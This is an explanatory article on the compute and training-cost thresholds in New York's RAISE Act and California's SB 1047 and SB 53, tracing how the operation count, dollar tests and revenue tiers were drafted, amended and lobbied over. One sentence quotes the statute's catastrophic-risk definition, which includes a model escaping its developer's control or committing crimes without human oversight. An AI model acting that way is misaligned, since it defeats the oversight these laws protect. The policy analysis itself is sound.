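# Compute and training-cost thresholds in New York's RAISE Act and other US state bills

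## What do these bills regulate, and how do they decide who is covered?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York law that regulates companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. California and Illinois have enacted similar laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Legislators in other states, including Michigan, have introduced similar bills, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

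New York's law does not cover most of the AI industry. It applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, so a firm that trains a modest model of its own has no duties under the law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host, license or build on other people's models are also outside the definition of a regulated developer. A hospital that rents a chatbot, for example, has no duties under the law. Some state bills also set a dollar threshold for the cost of training. New York had one in 2025 but dropped it in 2026, when the state began sorting developers by revenue instead.

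### Training runs and operations

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are close to random when training starts. The computer passes a piece of text or an image through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of data. This whole process is called a training run, and for the largest models it takes thousands of chips working for weeks or months.

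The computation consists of additions and multiplications, each of which counts as one operation. The term in the statutes is "integer or floating-point operations", which means arithmetic on whole numbers or on numbers with a decimal point. The figure is the total number of operations regardless of speed, so slow machines running for a year can reach the same count as fast machines running for a month.

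The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or a hundred trillion trillion. Eight billion people each doing one sum per second, nonstop, would need about 400 million years to do that many. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need ten million seconds at full speed, or about 116 days. Real chips are idle part of the time while data reaches them, so a real run would take longer or need more chips.

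Engineers estimate the count before they begin, with a rule of thumb: six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 1.02 × 10^26 operations. That is just over the line. With half as much data the same model would be far below it. (The rule assumes that the model uses all its weights on every token, which many recent designs do not.)

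### Why lawmakers use a number known in advance

Legislators are concerned with what a model can do, and they treat the compute used to train it only as an indication of that. The 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act, New York State Senate bill S. 8828, concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

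Nobody can test for any of that before a model exists. Testing afterward takes time and judgment, and a law that applied only to models already found dangerous would give developers a reason not to look very hard. Developers can estimate the operation count before training because they choose the model's size and the amount of data in advance. Under the amendment, a person who has only "initiated" training is already a frontier developer, the law's name for anyone it regulates, if that person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. Coverage can therefore begin as soon as a training run starts, but a plan to train is not enough.

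The drawback of this choice is that the operation count measures the computation used and indicates little about a model's abilities. A clumsy developer could use 10^26 operations on a mediocre model, while a skilled one might get dangerous abilities out of fewer. The amendment handles the first case reasonably well, since the largest developers must set their own thresholds for judging whether a model has catastrophic capabilities, and a harmless model will presumably pass. It doesn't address the second case, because the law doesn't require anyone to assess a capable model that stays below the compute threshold.

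The 2026 law also counts compute used after the main training run for fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training through rewards for good answers) and other material modifications. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

### Count, cost and revenue

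The bills use operation count, compute cost and company revenue to decide who is covered. Compute cost is the price of the computing used in training, and a rule based on it is a cost test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, values that computing at average published US cloud prices when training starts, regardless of what the developer paid. A company that owns its chips and a company that rents them therefore get the same figure for the same run. The figure covers only the final training run and excludes salaries, data and failed experiments. Some laws also use a revenue test, which is based on the company's annual revenue.

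A bill can join two tests with "and" or with "or", and the choice changes who is covered. Take three invented models:

- Model A used 2 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $150 million.
- Model B also used 2 × 10^26 operations, but its developer trained it later, when computing was cheaper, and it cost $60 million.
- Model C used only 5 × 10^25 operations, on slow and expensive machines, and cost $120 million.

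Adding a cost test to a law that covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations can only narrow its coverage if the tests are joined by "and", or widen it if they are joined by "or". If the law requires more than 10^26 operations *and* a compute cost above $100 million, it drops models that pass the operation count but not the cost test. If it requires more than 10^26 operations *or* a compute cost above $100 million, it keeps those models and adds any that pass only the cost test. A dollar figure joined by "and" may therefore look like an extra burden on developers when it exempts some of them.

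The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered models in either of two ways. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the main definition as a double threshold, which required both more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, had the same pairing. The New York bill also covered models made by distillation if their compute cost was above $5 million.

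Knowledge distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one, or on the larger one's outputs, so that the smaller model gains similar abilities. Because most of the expensive work went into the larger model, the smaller one can cost little to train and use far fewer than 10^26 operations. A law that counts only the smaller model's own training would not cover it, however capable it is.

### Tests on the model and tests on the company

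A developer's legal position depends on both the number of operations used to train a model and the company's revenue. The two are easy to confuse because news reports often shorten the criteria to "companies with more than $500 million in revenue".

The 2025 version regulated "large developers". These were companies that had trained at least one frontier model, as the bill defined the term, and had spent more than $100 million in total compute costs on training frontier models. The bill counted this spending "in aggregate", with no time limit, so spending from several years added up. The Future of Privacy Forum instead describes the condition as a test of annual spending, which would be much harder to meet.

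The 2026 law has two tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, or starts a training run intended to exceed that amount, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

A startup with $40 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer in the lower tier. If a corporation with $2 billion in revenue controlled that startup, the startup would move into the upper tier. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue that trains a model with 10^24 operations is in neither tier, because revenue matters only once a developer has crossed the operation threshold.

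Two other limits apply regardless of the numerical thresholds. Under New York State Senate bill S. 8828, the law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

### What the line decides

The 2026 law places two main duties on frontier developers of any size. First, they must publish a transparency report on their website when they release a new frontier model. For a smaller developer, this is a short document that gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to get in touch. A model card or system card, the technical description that many developers already publish, is enough if it contains the same information, as the law firm Wiley points out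 in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Second, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

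Large frontier developers have many more duties. They must publish, follow and annually review a frontier AI framework that details how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must summarize the model's risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must send the state summaries of risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They must also file a disclosure statement covering ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the oversight costs.

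The tiers also differ in penalties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law, but the clause provides no fine for it. In practice, the revenue threshold may therefore matter more to a company than the compute threshold.

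The threshold stayed at 10^26 operations, but crossing it had considerably heavier consequences in the 2025 version of the bill. A large developer had to write and publish a safety and security protocol, keep records of its tests and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also barred it from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the removal of the deployment ban perhaps the most significant change between the two versions.

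### Timeline

The RAISE Act has two versions because a New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill can sign it on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it. The amending bill is called a chapter amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way, and its chapter amendment replaced the 2025 text entirely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, print edition) gives the amendment's dates.

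DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, now runs the system. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. From 2028, DIGIT will publish a yearly report in which it can recommend changes to the law, but the amendment does not expressly let it change the 10^26 threshold.

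| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Sponsors introduce the RAISE Act, in the Assembly on 5 March and in the Senate on 27 March |
| June 2025 | The legislature passes the bill, with the operation count and the cost test |
| 19 December 2025 | Governor Hochul signs it, with amendments agreed |
| 6 January 2026 | Lawmakers introduce the chapter amendment |
| 11 March 2026 | The amendment passes the second chamber |
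| 27 March 2026 | Governor Hochul signs the amendment |
| 10 November 2026 | The registration portal opens |
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect |

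## Why add a dollar figure to a count of operations?

California's SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with $100 million in compute cost before New York did. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener defended the operation count as a way to exclude models too weak to do serious harm. Four months after introducing the bill, he added the dollar figure to reassure startups that the bill was not aimed at them.

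### How the figure entered California's bill

Supporters cited $100 million from the day the bill was introduced, but only to describe its reach. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024), estimated that training a system with 10^26 operations would cost more than that. The estimate had no legal force, so the bill would still have covered a model trained with that many operations for $40 million.

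Until June 2024, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with fewer operations if their developers could reasonably expect them to match a 10^26-operation model from 2024 on common benchmarks. Because the comparison year was fixed, this second rule would have covered smaller and smaller models as training methods improved. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics worried about this rule and also expected many models to pass 10^26 operations before long.

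On 20 May, Wiener wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that the bill applied only to models "today costing over $100 million". The figure described the models covered but was not yet a test in the bill. He added that he was looking for changes to make clear to startups and academics that they would face no new requirements. He announced the cost test at a town hall before filing it. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* also quotes Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, who said the definition was meant for "a very narrow group of developers".

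The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 5 June, required a covered model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. It indexed the dollar figure to California's consumer price index from 1 January 2026. It also deleted the similar-performance rule, so efficient models below 10^26 operations were no longer covered. The cost test excluded models above 10^26 operations if their compute cost $100 million or less.

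A month later, Wiener stated his motive in a letter to the startup investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) said that his commitment to avoid "unintentionally sweeping in startups" had led to the $100 million requirement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that lobbyists and exaggerated claims had bullied Wiener into it. The two accounts are compatible. Wiener was certainly under pressure, but Mowshowitz is inferring that lobbying caused this particular amendment.

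Legislators went on adjusting the definition over the summer:

| Version of SB 1047 | Newly trained models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Treated as derivatives of the original model |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million, indexed | Treated as separate models if fine-tuning used over 25% of the original operation count |
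| Committee amendments, June | The same until 2027, when an agency could reset the operation count but not the dollar figure | At least 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning on a covered model, with no dollar figure |
| Final text, August | The same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

The final wording is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings, so it could overlook smaller models that were just as dangerous. The cost test did not address that objection, because it excluded even more models from the bill.

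### A limit on the regulator

Under the June committee amendments, a new state agency could change the operation threshold from 2027 onward. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 18 June hearing, gives reasons to lower or raise it. Better data and model designs might one day make a 10^25-operation model dangerous. Alternatively, 10^26-operation models might prove harmless, and without a higher threshold the agency would waste time on them while far larger models existed.

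Only the legislature, not the agency, could change the $100 million threshold. If the agency had cut the operation count to 10^25 in 2027, a startup training a new model for $15 million would still have had no duties, because its training cost would have been below the threshold. The committee cited this when it argued that the bill's requirements were not onerous.

The $10 million figure for fine-tuning worked the same way. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so anyone who passed the fine-tuning count would also pass the dollar test. The dollar test would have mattered only if computing became about three times cheaper or the agency lowered the count. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents the $10 million figure as a permanent protection for people who build on open models, and stresses that no government agency could change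 it.

This is a better reason for a dollar figure than most of those raised in public, though it depends on an agency having power over the operation count. The guarantee also prevented the agency from responding fully if smaller or cheaper models became dangerous. The committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to change the figure if the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of critical harm.

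### Cheaper computing

A fixed operation count applies to smaller companies over time, because the same amount of training costs less each year. *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a16z's reply to Wiener, compares the bill to 1990s export controls that restricted the sale of "supercomputers" based on a speed that today's smartphones would meet.

The premise about prices is sound. In the first half of 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark roughly estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented older chips, according to Mowshowitz. The dollar figure was therefore close to the cost of that many operations when Wiener added it, and on Clark's lower estimate a model would already reach the operation count before the dollar figure.

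Cheaper computing and more efficient algorithms have opposite effects on how many models a fixed count covers. Cheaper computing lets more companies afford 10^26 operations, which widens coverage. Better algorithms let a company reach the same ability with fewer operations, which takes capable models out of coverage. Midha (2024), an a16z partner who opposed the bill, said in the interview *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that both trends would soon bring many more models under a fixed count. Efficiency gains would have widened the bill's reach only under the similar-performance rule, which Wiener had deleted two weeks before the interview appeared.

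The cost test stops a fixed operation count from covering smaller companies, but it overcorrects. The bill covered a newly trained model only if its training run used more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million. The threshold was therefore the larger of 10^26 operations and the number of operations that $100 million would buy.

At $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, so the two thresholds are equal. At 50 cents, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, and models between 1 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 are no longer covered. At 25 cents, the effective threshold is 4 × 10^26 operations. Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, concluded that the amendment would make the bill weaker over time instead of stronger.

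Chilson, Stout, Nelson and colleagues (2024), who opposed the bill, raised the same problem in *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter*. They pointed out that one company could train a model above the threshold and face regulation, while a competitor that trained six months later faced none. They exaggerated in adding that the first company would be regulated "in perpetuity", because the yearly duties lasted only as long as the model stayed in use or available. But the bill would still have treated the two companies differently for a reason unrelated to the danger of either model.

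Mowshowitz hoped this would matter little, since the largest developers would soon be spending far more than $100 million on a model, and any cheaper model would trail behind an existing, bigger one. That is reasonable if the law is meant to watch the most advanced models, but less convincing if it is meant to prevent mass casualties, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so after a rival releases a better one.

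Raising the operation count from time to time would also have been a simpler remedy for falling prices, and the committee's amendments already allowed for it. An agency could have checked what models of a given size could do before exempting them from the law, whereas a cost test exempts them automatically as prices fall, whatever they can do.

### Inflation

General inflation only slightly offsets this loosening. A fixed $100 million figure falls in real terms as other prices rise, so it covers more models than an indexed figure would. SB 1047 indexed its figure to inflation, but the definition in New York's 2025 bill did not.

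Suppose, for illustration, that the price of computing halves every two years, general inflation runs at 3 percent, and the two tests start out equal, with $100 million buying 10^26 operations. After ten years, New York's unindexed $100 million would buy 32 times as many operations, putting the threshold at 3.2 × 10^27. California's indexed figure would have grown to about $134 million, putting the threshold at 4.3 × 10^27. New York's version would have covered more models than California's, but the threshold would have risen more than thirtyfold under both.

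### A promise to startups

A founder can tell whether the company has $100 million to spend on a training run without knowing what a floating-point operation is. Supporters of California's SB 1047 relied heavily on this. Wiener's July letter described the bill as covering only models "costing more than $100 million to train, i.e., only large labs, not startups". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* opened its short summary with the two dollar figures and gave the operation count later. Ordinary voters would plausibly also find dollars easier to follow, but this is an inference from how supporters talked, as Wiener's letters addressed founders, investors and researchers.

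The promise did not win over opponents. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported two days after the June amendment that entrepreneurs were campaigning harder against the bill. In August a16z called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", saying that even early-stage startups routinely had training costs above it.

The firm's evidence for this was thin. It cited startups that had raised more than $100 million from investors, but the bill's dollar threshold applied only to the cost of the computing used to train one model, and that model also had to pass 10^26 operations. In its letter, the firm also listed at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. None came from the kind of small company the firm was defending. The firm also misapplied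 the 3 × 10^25 threshold to whole training runs, when it covered only operations spent on *fine-tuning* a covered model.

The firm was right, at least, that under the version of the bill it was responding to, a company could become responsible for a fine-tuned model without meeting any dollar threshold. Wiener therefore oversimplified when he claimed that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. The final text added the $10 million threshold less than two weeks later.

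Opponents also said that nobody knew what counted as cost. Midha asked whether it included salaries, data, human feedback and earlier training runs. The June text partly settled this by pricing the "quantity of computing power" used in training at average cloud rates, which leaves out wages and data. It was less clear whether earlier and failed runs counted. Chilson and colleagues raised a more practical worry, that the state would have a reason to examine companies' finances to check that they were below the threshold. An operation count also needs checking, but a cost test adds a second figure that can be disputed.

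Wiener imprecisely wrote that a developer must "spend" at least $100 million. His bill, like New York's, used market prices, whatever the developer had paid. Readers can also easily miss that a model must meet both the compute and cost tests. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025), a bill-tracking page with a machine-written summary, describes New York's version as covering models with over 10^26 operations *or* a cost above $100 million. This wrongly implies that the cost test extends coverage to more models, when it actually excludes some.

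### Ability to pay

Wiener also pointed to developers' resources, saying in a statement that MultiState quotes that the bill focused on "well-resourced developers" and left startups free to innovate. A company that can spend $100 million on computing for a single model can presumably afford to write a safety plan and test for a few extreme risks. Mowshowitz was blunter and had no patience for anyone who spent that much and still claimed to be small.

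The venture capital firm a16z objected that AI startups spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers. This is a fair point about cash flow, because a company that had enough money for a large training run may have much less afterward. Still, compliance would have to be very expensive to matter much beside a $100 million run, and the firm's letter gives no estimate of the cost.

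The reasoning is weaker for companies whose training costs fall below the threshold. One of the richest companies in the world could train a 10^26-operation model for $60 million and have no obligations under SB 1047, although it could easily afford to comply. The cost of one project is a poor indicator of a company's size, and the mismatch grows as computing gets cheaper.

California's next bill, SB 53, used revenue as a direct measure of company size. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding an annual revenue threshold of $100 million to the bill, alongside its operation count, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Wiener had given the same reason for the cost test a year earlier.

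### New York's sponsors and their opponents

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. A press release on the New York State Senate website, published after the bill passed, describes it as requiring "the largest AI companies" to create basic safety and security protocols for severe risks. This wording shows an intent to keep the law narrow, which would explain a cost test, but would explain a higher operation count or a revenue test equally well.

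The similarity between the two bills' definitions is almost certainly not a coincidence, which strongly suggests that the sponsors took this pairing from California. Both bills use the same operation count and dollar figure, join them with "and", and calculate cost from average cloud prices as assessed by the developer. New York's maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million also match SB 1047's penalties of 10 and 30 percent of compute cost for a model that cost exactly $100 million, though that may be a coincidence.

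Writing after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that a16z had circulated a memo against it and that Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that had also opposed SB 1047, had called it "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz replied that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything. His reply was much closer to the truth about who had legal duties, since hardly anyone was training models at that scale. But the exchange suggests that a cost test does little to prevent this line of attack, because opponents talked about startups even though New York's sponsors had written the $100 million figure into the definition from California.

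A commenter on the same article noted the opposite problem, that cheaper hardware would make it easier to stay under New York's $100 million threshold.

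## How did New York's definitions change before the vote?

The RAISE Act's sponsors rewrote the bill twice between March and June 2025. The Senate bill, S. 6953, had an original print, an A print and a B print (New York's term for numbered versions of a bill). The operation count and the $100 million cost test for a single model stayed the same. The sponsors changed how a developer would calculate compute cost, where a separate $5 million threshold applied, and what a covered company had to do.

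| | Original print, 27 March | A print, 3 June | B print, 9 June (passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost | Computing used in training, at average US cloud market prices | Same computing, at average *published* market prices | Computing used in the *final training run*, at average published market prices |
| Frontier model, main branch | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Same | Same |
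| Frontier model, distilled branch | Any model distilled from a main-branch model | Same | Only if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeds $5 million |
| Large developer | Has trained a frontier model costing over $5 million and spent over $100 million in aggregate | Same | Has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in aggregate |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of total compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million, depending on severity |
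| Cost reporting | Yearly, to the attorney general | None | None |
| Audit | Yearly, by an independent third party | Same | None |
| Duties before training | Write a safety protocol, publish it and send it to the attorney general | Write a protocol and send it to the state's homeland security division | None |

### The original print

To count as a large developer under the New York State Senate's original print, a company had to have trained at least one frontier model with a compute cost above $5 million and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The $5 million condition seems to matter only for a company whose frontier models were all distilled, because any other frontier model already had to cost more than $100 million. For example, a company that spent $120 million training thirty distilled models at $4 million each would not have been a large developer, because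 none of the models passed $5 million.

Penalties also depended on compute cost. Each year, a large developer had to send the attorney general the updated total compute cost of its frontier models. The maximum fine was 5 percent of that total for a first violation and 15 percent for any later one. For a developer with a $200 million total, the limits were $10 million and $30 million.

California's SB 1047 had set maximum fines at 10 and 30 percent of the compute cost of one model. New York halved those rates but applied them to the combined compute cost of every frontier model the company had trained. A company with two models that each used $100 million of compute could have faced a first fine of up to $10 million under either bill. With ten such models, the limit would have been $50 million in New York and still $10 million in California.

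This method had the advantage of raising fines as spending on AI grew. But the percentage applied to the total "as reported by the large developer", so a company could lower its possible fine by reporting a lower cost. The original print prohibited knowingly false statements and required a yearly outside audit of compliance. It was less clear how a fine would be calculated if a company broke the law before filing its first report, since there would be no reported total.

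The original print also placed duties on companies that were not yet large developers. A company planning a training run that would make it a large developer had to write and publish a safety and security protocol before starting the run. It could leave out the parts describing how it would test the model.

### The A print

The Assembly printed its A version on 16 May, according to FastDemocracy (2025), a bill-tracking service. The Senate printed its A version on 3 June. In the Senate version, the sponsors replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

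Those are exactly the amounts that the original percentages produced for a developer with a $200 million total. The sponsors may have started from that calculation or from SB 1047's percentages, or they may have chosen round numbers. The change raised the maximum for developers with totals below $200 million and lowered it for those above. For example, the maximum first fine rose from $6 million to $10 million at a total of $120 million, and fell from $50 million to $10 million at a total of $1 billion. Since a company's total could only grow, the fixed fines would also have become smaller relative to its total if it kept training frontier models.

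Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, said in *The RAISE Act*, a May interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that companies would make decisions about risks on this scale separately from fines "in the 8 figures". Labenz observed that large companies sometimes pay about $30 million to settle a lawsuit. Both points suggest the fixed fines would have been a weak deterrent for the richest developers, although the attorney general could also have asked a court to order a company to comply.

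With fixed fines, the state no longer needed a cost figure to calculate a penalty, and the sponsors dropped the yearly cost report. But the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer still depended on compute cost, so the state lost regular information about the costs that determined coverage. The loss was limited because only companies that already counted as large developers had to file the report. A company that wrongly put itself below the threshold would have filed nothing under either version of the bill.

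Adding "published" to the definition of compute cost let companies and the state look up the same prices. Large customers often negotiate private discounts, and an average of all market prices might have to include them. Suppose a training run takes 30 million chip-hours, cloud companies advertise a price of $4 an hour, and private discounts bring the average price paid down to $3. The run costs $120 million at published prices and $90 million at the discounted average, so the choice of prices would decide whether the model met the cost test. Where discounts are common, using published prices probably brings slightly more models under the law.

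The A print also reduced what a company had to do before training. The company still had to write a protocol but no longer had to publish it, and only had to send a redacted copy to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The division replaced the attorney general as the recipient of protocols, audit reports and incident reports, though the attorney general could still ask to see them.

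### The B print

The sponsors made much larger changes on 9 June. In the Senate's B print, they limited compute cost to the "final training run", excluding failed and experimental runs. The Assembly's B print has the same definitions.

They also moved the $5 million threshold from the definition of a large developer to that of a distilled frontier model, so a large developer's distilled models below that threshold no longer counted as frontier models. The aggregate test stayed at $100 million, but the narrower definition of compute cost now applied to it too, because the bill measured the aggregate in compute costs.

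The changes before the vote removed the duty that applied before training. Only a company that "has trained" a frontier model counted as a large developer, and it had to meet its main duties before deploying one. A newcomer could therefore complete its first very large training run without a safety protocol, as long as it wrote one before using the model or offering it to others. The 2026 law covers companies from the start of such a run.

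The B print also dropped the requirement that companies hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. Under the first two prints, the auditor would have seen unredacted documents, assessed the company's internal controls and written a signed report, and the company would have had to publish a redacted copy. The B print still required companies to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

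The bill no longer included a section from the earlier prints that barred large developers from retaliating against employees who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, and set a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee. Bores had said in the interview that New York already protected people who reported illegal conduct, and that his bill would extend this protection to those who reported catastrophic risks that might not be illegal.

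Several other changes made it harder to hold a developer responsible for harm:

- Under the earlier prints, harm caused by another person could count if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The B print required the developer's activities to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the other person's conduct to be a reasonably foreseeable result. It also had to be possible to prevent or reduce the harm through better design, security or safety protocols.
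- A crime carried out by a model counted only if the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention", where the earlier prints had said "limited".
- Courts no longer had an express instruction to look past a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid liability.
- The B print stated that the bill gave private individuals no right to sue.

A few changes went the other way. The attorney general would again receive protocols and incident reports directly, alongside the homeland security division. The definition of a safety incident also expanded to include known cases of critical harm. Earlier prints had listed only events that showed an increased risk of it.

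### Who asked for the changes?

The prints record when a committee amended the bill but not who wanted the amendment. The best evidence about outside influence is Bores's own account in the May interview. He said he had begun with the public criticisms of SB 1047 and accepted about 95 percent of them. He then sent a draft to five or six major AI labs and asked them to mark the parts they could not accept. He sent them a revised draft around December 2024, and estimated he had adopted about 90 percent of what industry sent him.

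Bores had a reason to present the bill as a cooperative effort, and nobody can check the 90 percent figure without seeing the labs' comments. Most of this exchange took place before March, so it mainly explains the original print. It shows that AI companies helped shape the bill, but not that they requested any particular change in the A or B print.

When Labenz asked whether a softer bill might require only a published safety plan, Bores replied that the existing text was already the compromise. He called third-party audits "really core to the bill" and whistleblower protections "extremely core". About four weeks later, the bill contained neither, though they had been two of its four main requirements. Bores more likely gave them up to win votes, avoid a veto or reduce industry opposition than because he had changed his mind, but the evidence does not show which of these was the reason,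 or who insisted on the changes.

In May, Bores described the bill's four requirements as a safety plan, outside review of that plan, disclosure of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. After the vote, AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN 57 The RAISE Act* listed the four "guardrails" as a published safety plan, disclosure of major incidents, a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and penalties. The ban and the penalties had been in the bill from the start, but they now took the place of the outside review and the whistleblower protections.

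The change to the $5 million threshold probably has a different explanation. Bores told Labenz in May that a distilled model counted only if its developer had spent at least $5 million on it. But the original print attached the figure to the developer and set no minimum cost for a distilled model. When the sponsors moved the figure in June, they brought the text into line with what Bores had already said, so the change may have been a drafting correction rather than a concession.

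Lobbying continued. Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, complained of "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in the New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). But the release dates from December and the phrase describes opposition to the bill as a whole, so it is weak evidence about what happened in the first week of June.

Bores had also told companies that the June text could still change after the vote. The governor could negotiate a chapter amendment later in the year, and Bores said he would replace the definition of a frontier model if industry and academics agreed on a better one.

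### The votes

The sponsors issued the B print three days before the legislature's scheduled adjournment, which Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* gave as 12 June. Republicans in Congress were meanwhile trying to block state AI laws for ten years, and more than 50 New York legislators had written to the Speaker of the House to object.

Support had grown since March. The original print named only one senator, Gounardes, while the B print named thirteen, including the Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. Open States' *A 6453* (2025) lists 48 sponsors for the Assembly bill.

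Both chambers passed the bill on 12 June. Open States' *S 6953* (2025) records that the Senate sent its bill to the Assembly, which substituted it for its own version before passing it. In a statement that day, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes compared the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars.

Bores relied on the thresholds when he defended the bill on the Assembly floor. Assembly Member Brian Maher asked whether someone who sorted company names in an Excel spreadsheet could face penalties for discrimination. Bores answered that the bill had no discrimination rules and that a spreadsheet was far below 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. He also cited an opponent's estimate that a company would need one full-time employee to comply. That estimate apparently came from Will Rinehart of the American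 Enterprise Institute, so it is not evidence of what the developers expected to spend.

The legislature did not deliver the bill to Governor Hochul until 9 December, ten days before she signed it.

### Summaries that describe the wrong print

Several published summaries confuse the bill that passed with an earlier print. The most consequential mistake is in the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), which says the law that Hochul signed in December 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The legislature had removed the $5 million condition before the vote. Cooley also attributes a yearly audit and a section on employee protections to the signed law, and mentions no minimum cost for distilled models. Its description, including fixed fines of $10 million and $30 million,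 matches the A print.

The error about the $5 million condition doesn't affect a company with an ordinary frontier model, which had to cost more than $100 million anyway. The other errors make it look as if the governor's negotiations weakened the law more than they did. Cooley says the 2026 amendment removed the audit and the employee section, but the sponsors had removed both in June 2025, before either chamber voted.

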